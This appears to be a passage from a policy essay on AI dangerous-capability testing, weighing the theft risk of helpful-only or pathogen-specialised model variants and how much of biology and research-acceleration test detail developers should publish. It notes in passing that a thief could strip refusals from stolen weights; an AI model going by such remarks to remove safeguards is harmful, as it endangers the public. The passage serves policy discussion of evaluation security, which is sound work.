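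A developer that builds a dangerous variant of its model risks having it stolen. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially when a company makes a helpful-only model outside its normal training process, but think that strict access controls can manage it. Anthropic and OpenAI already make helpful-only models and let outsiders use them, so the risk has not ruled out the practice. A helpful-only model also adds little for a thief who could steal the ordinary weights and remove the refusals. A version trained to excel at designing pathogens would be more dangerous, because it would save the thief the hardest part of the work. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict who can use such a version and delete it after testing, or in some cases to train on a similar but harmless task instead.

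Secrecy is easiest to justify for the details of biological tests, because they could help an attacker. Anthropic also removed many of its measures of AI research acceleration from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because it considers them sensitive. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies share such material with government institutes and publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. Anthropic already discloses token limits and numbers of attempts for several biology tests. Publishing the same information for the rest, along with staff hours and separate scores for the helpful-only and final versions, would reveal little about how to build a weapon.
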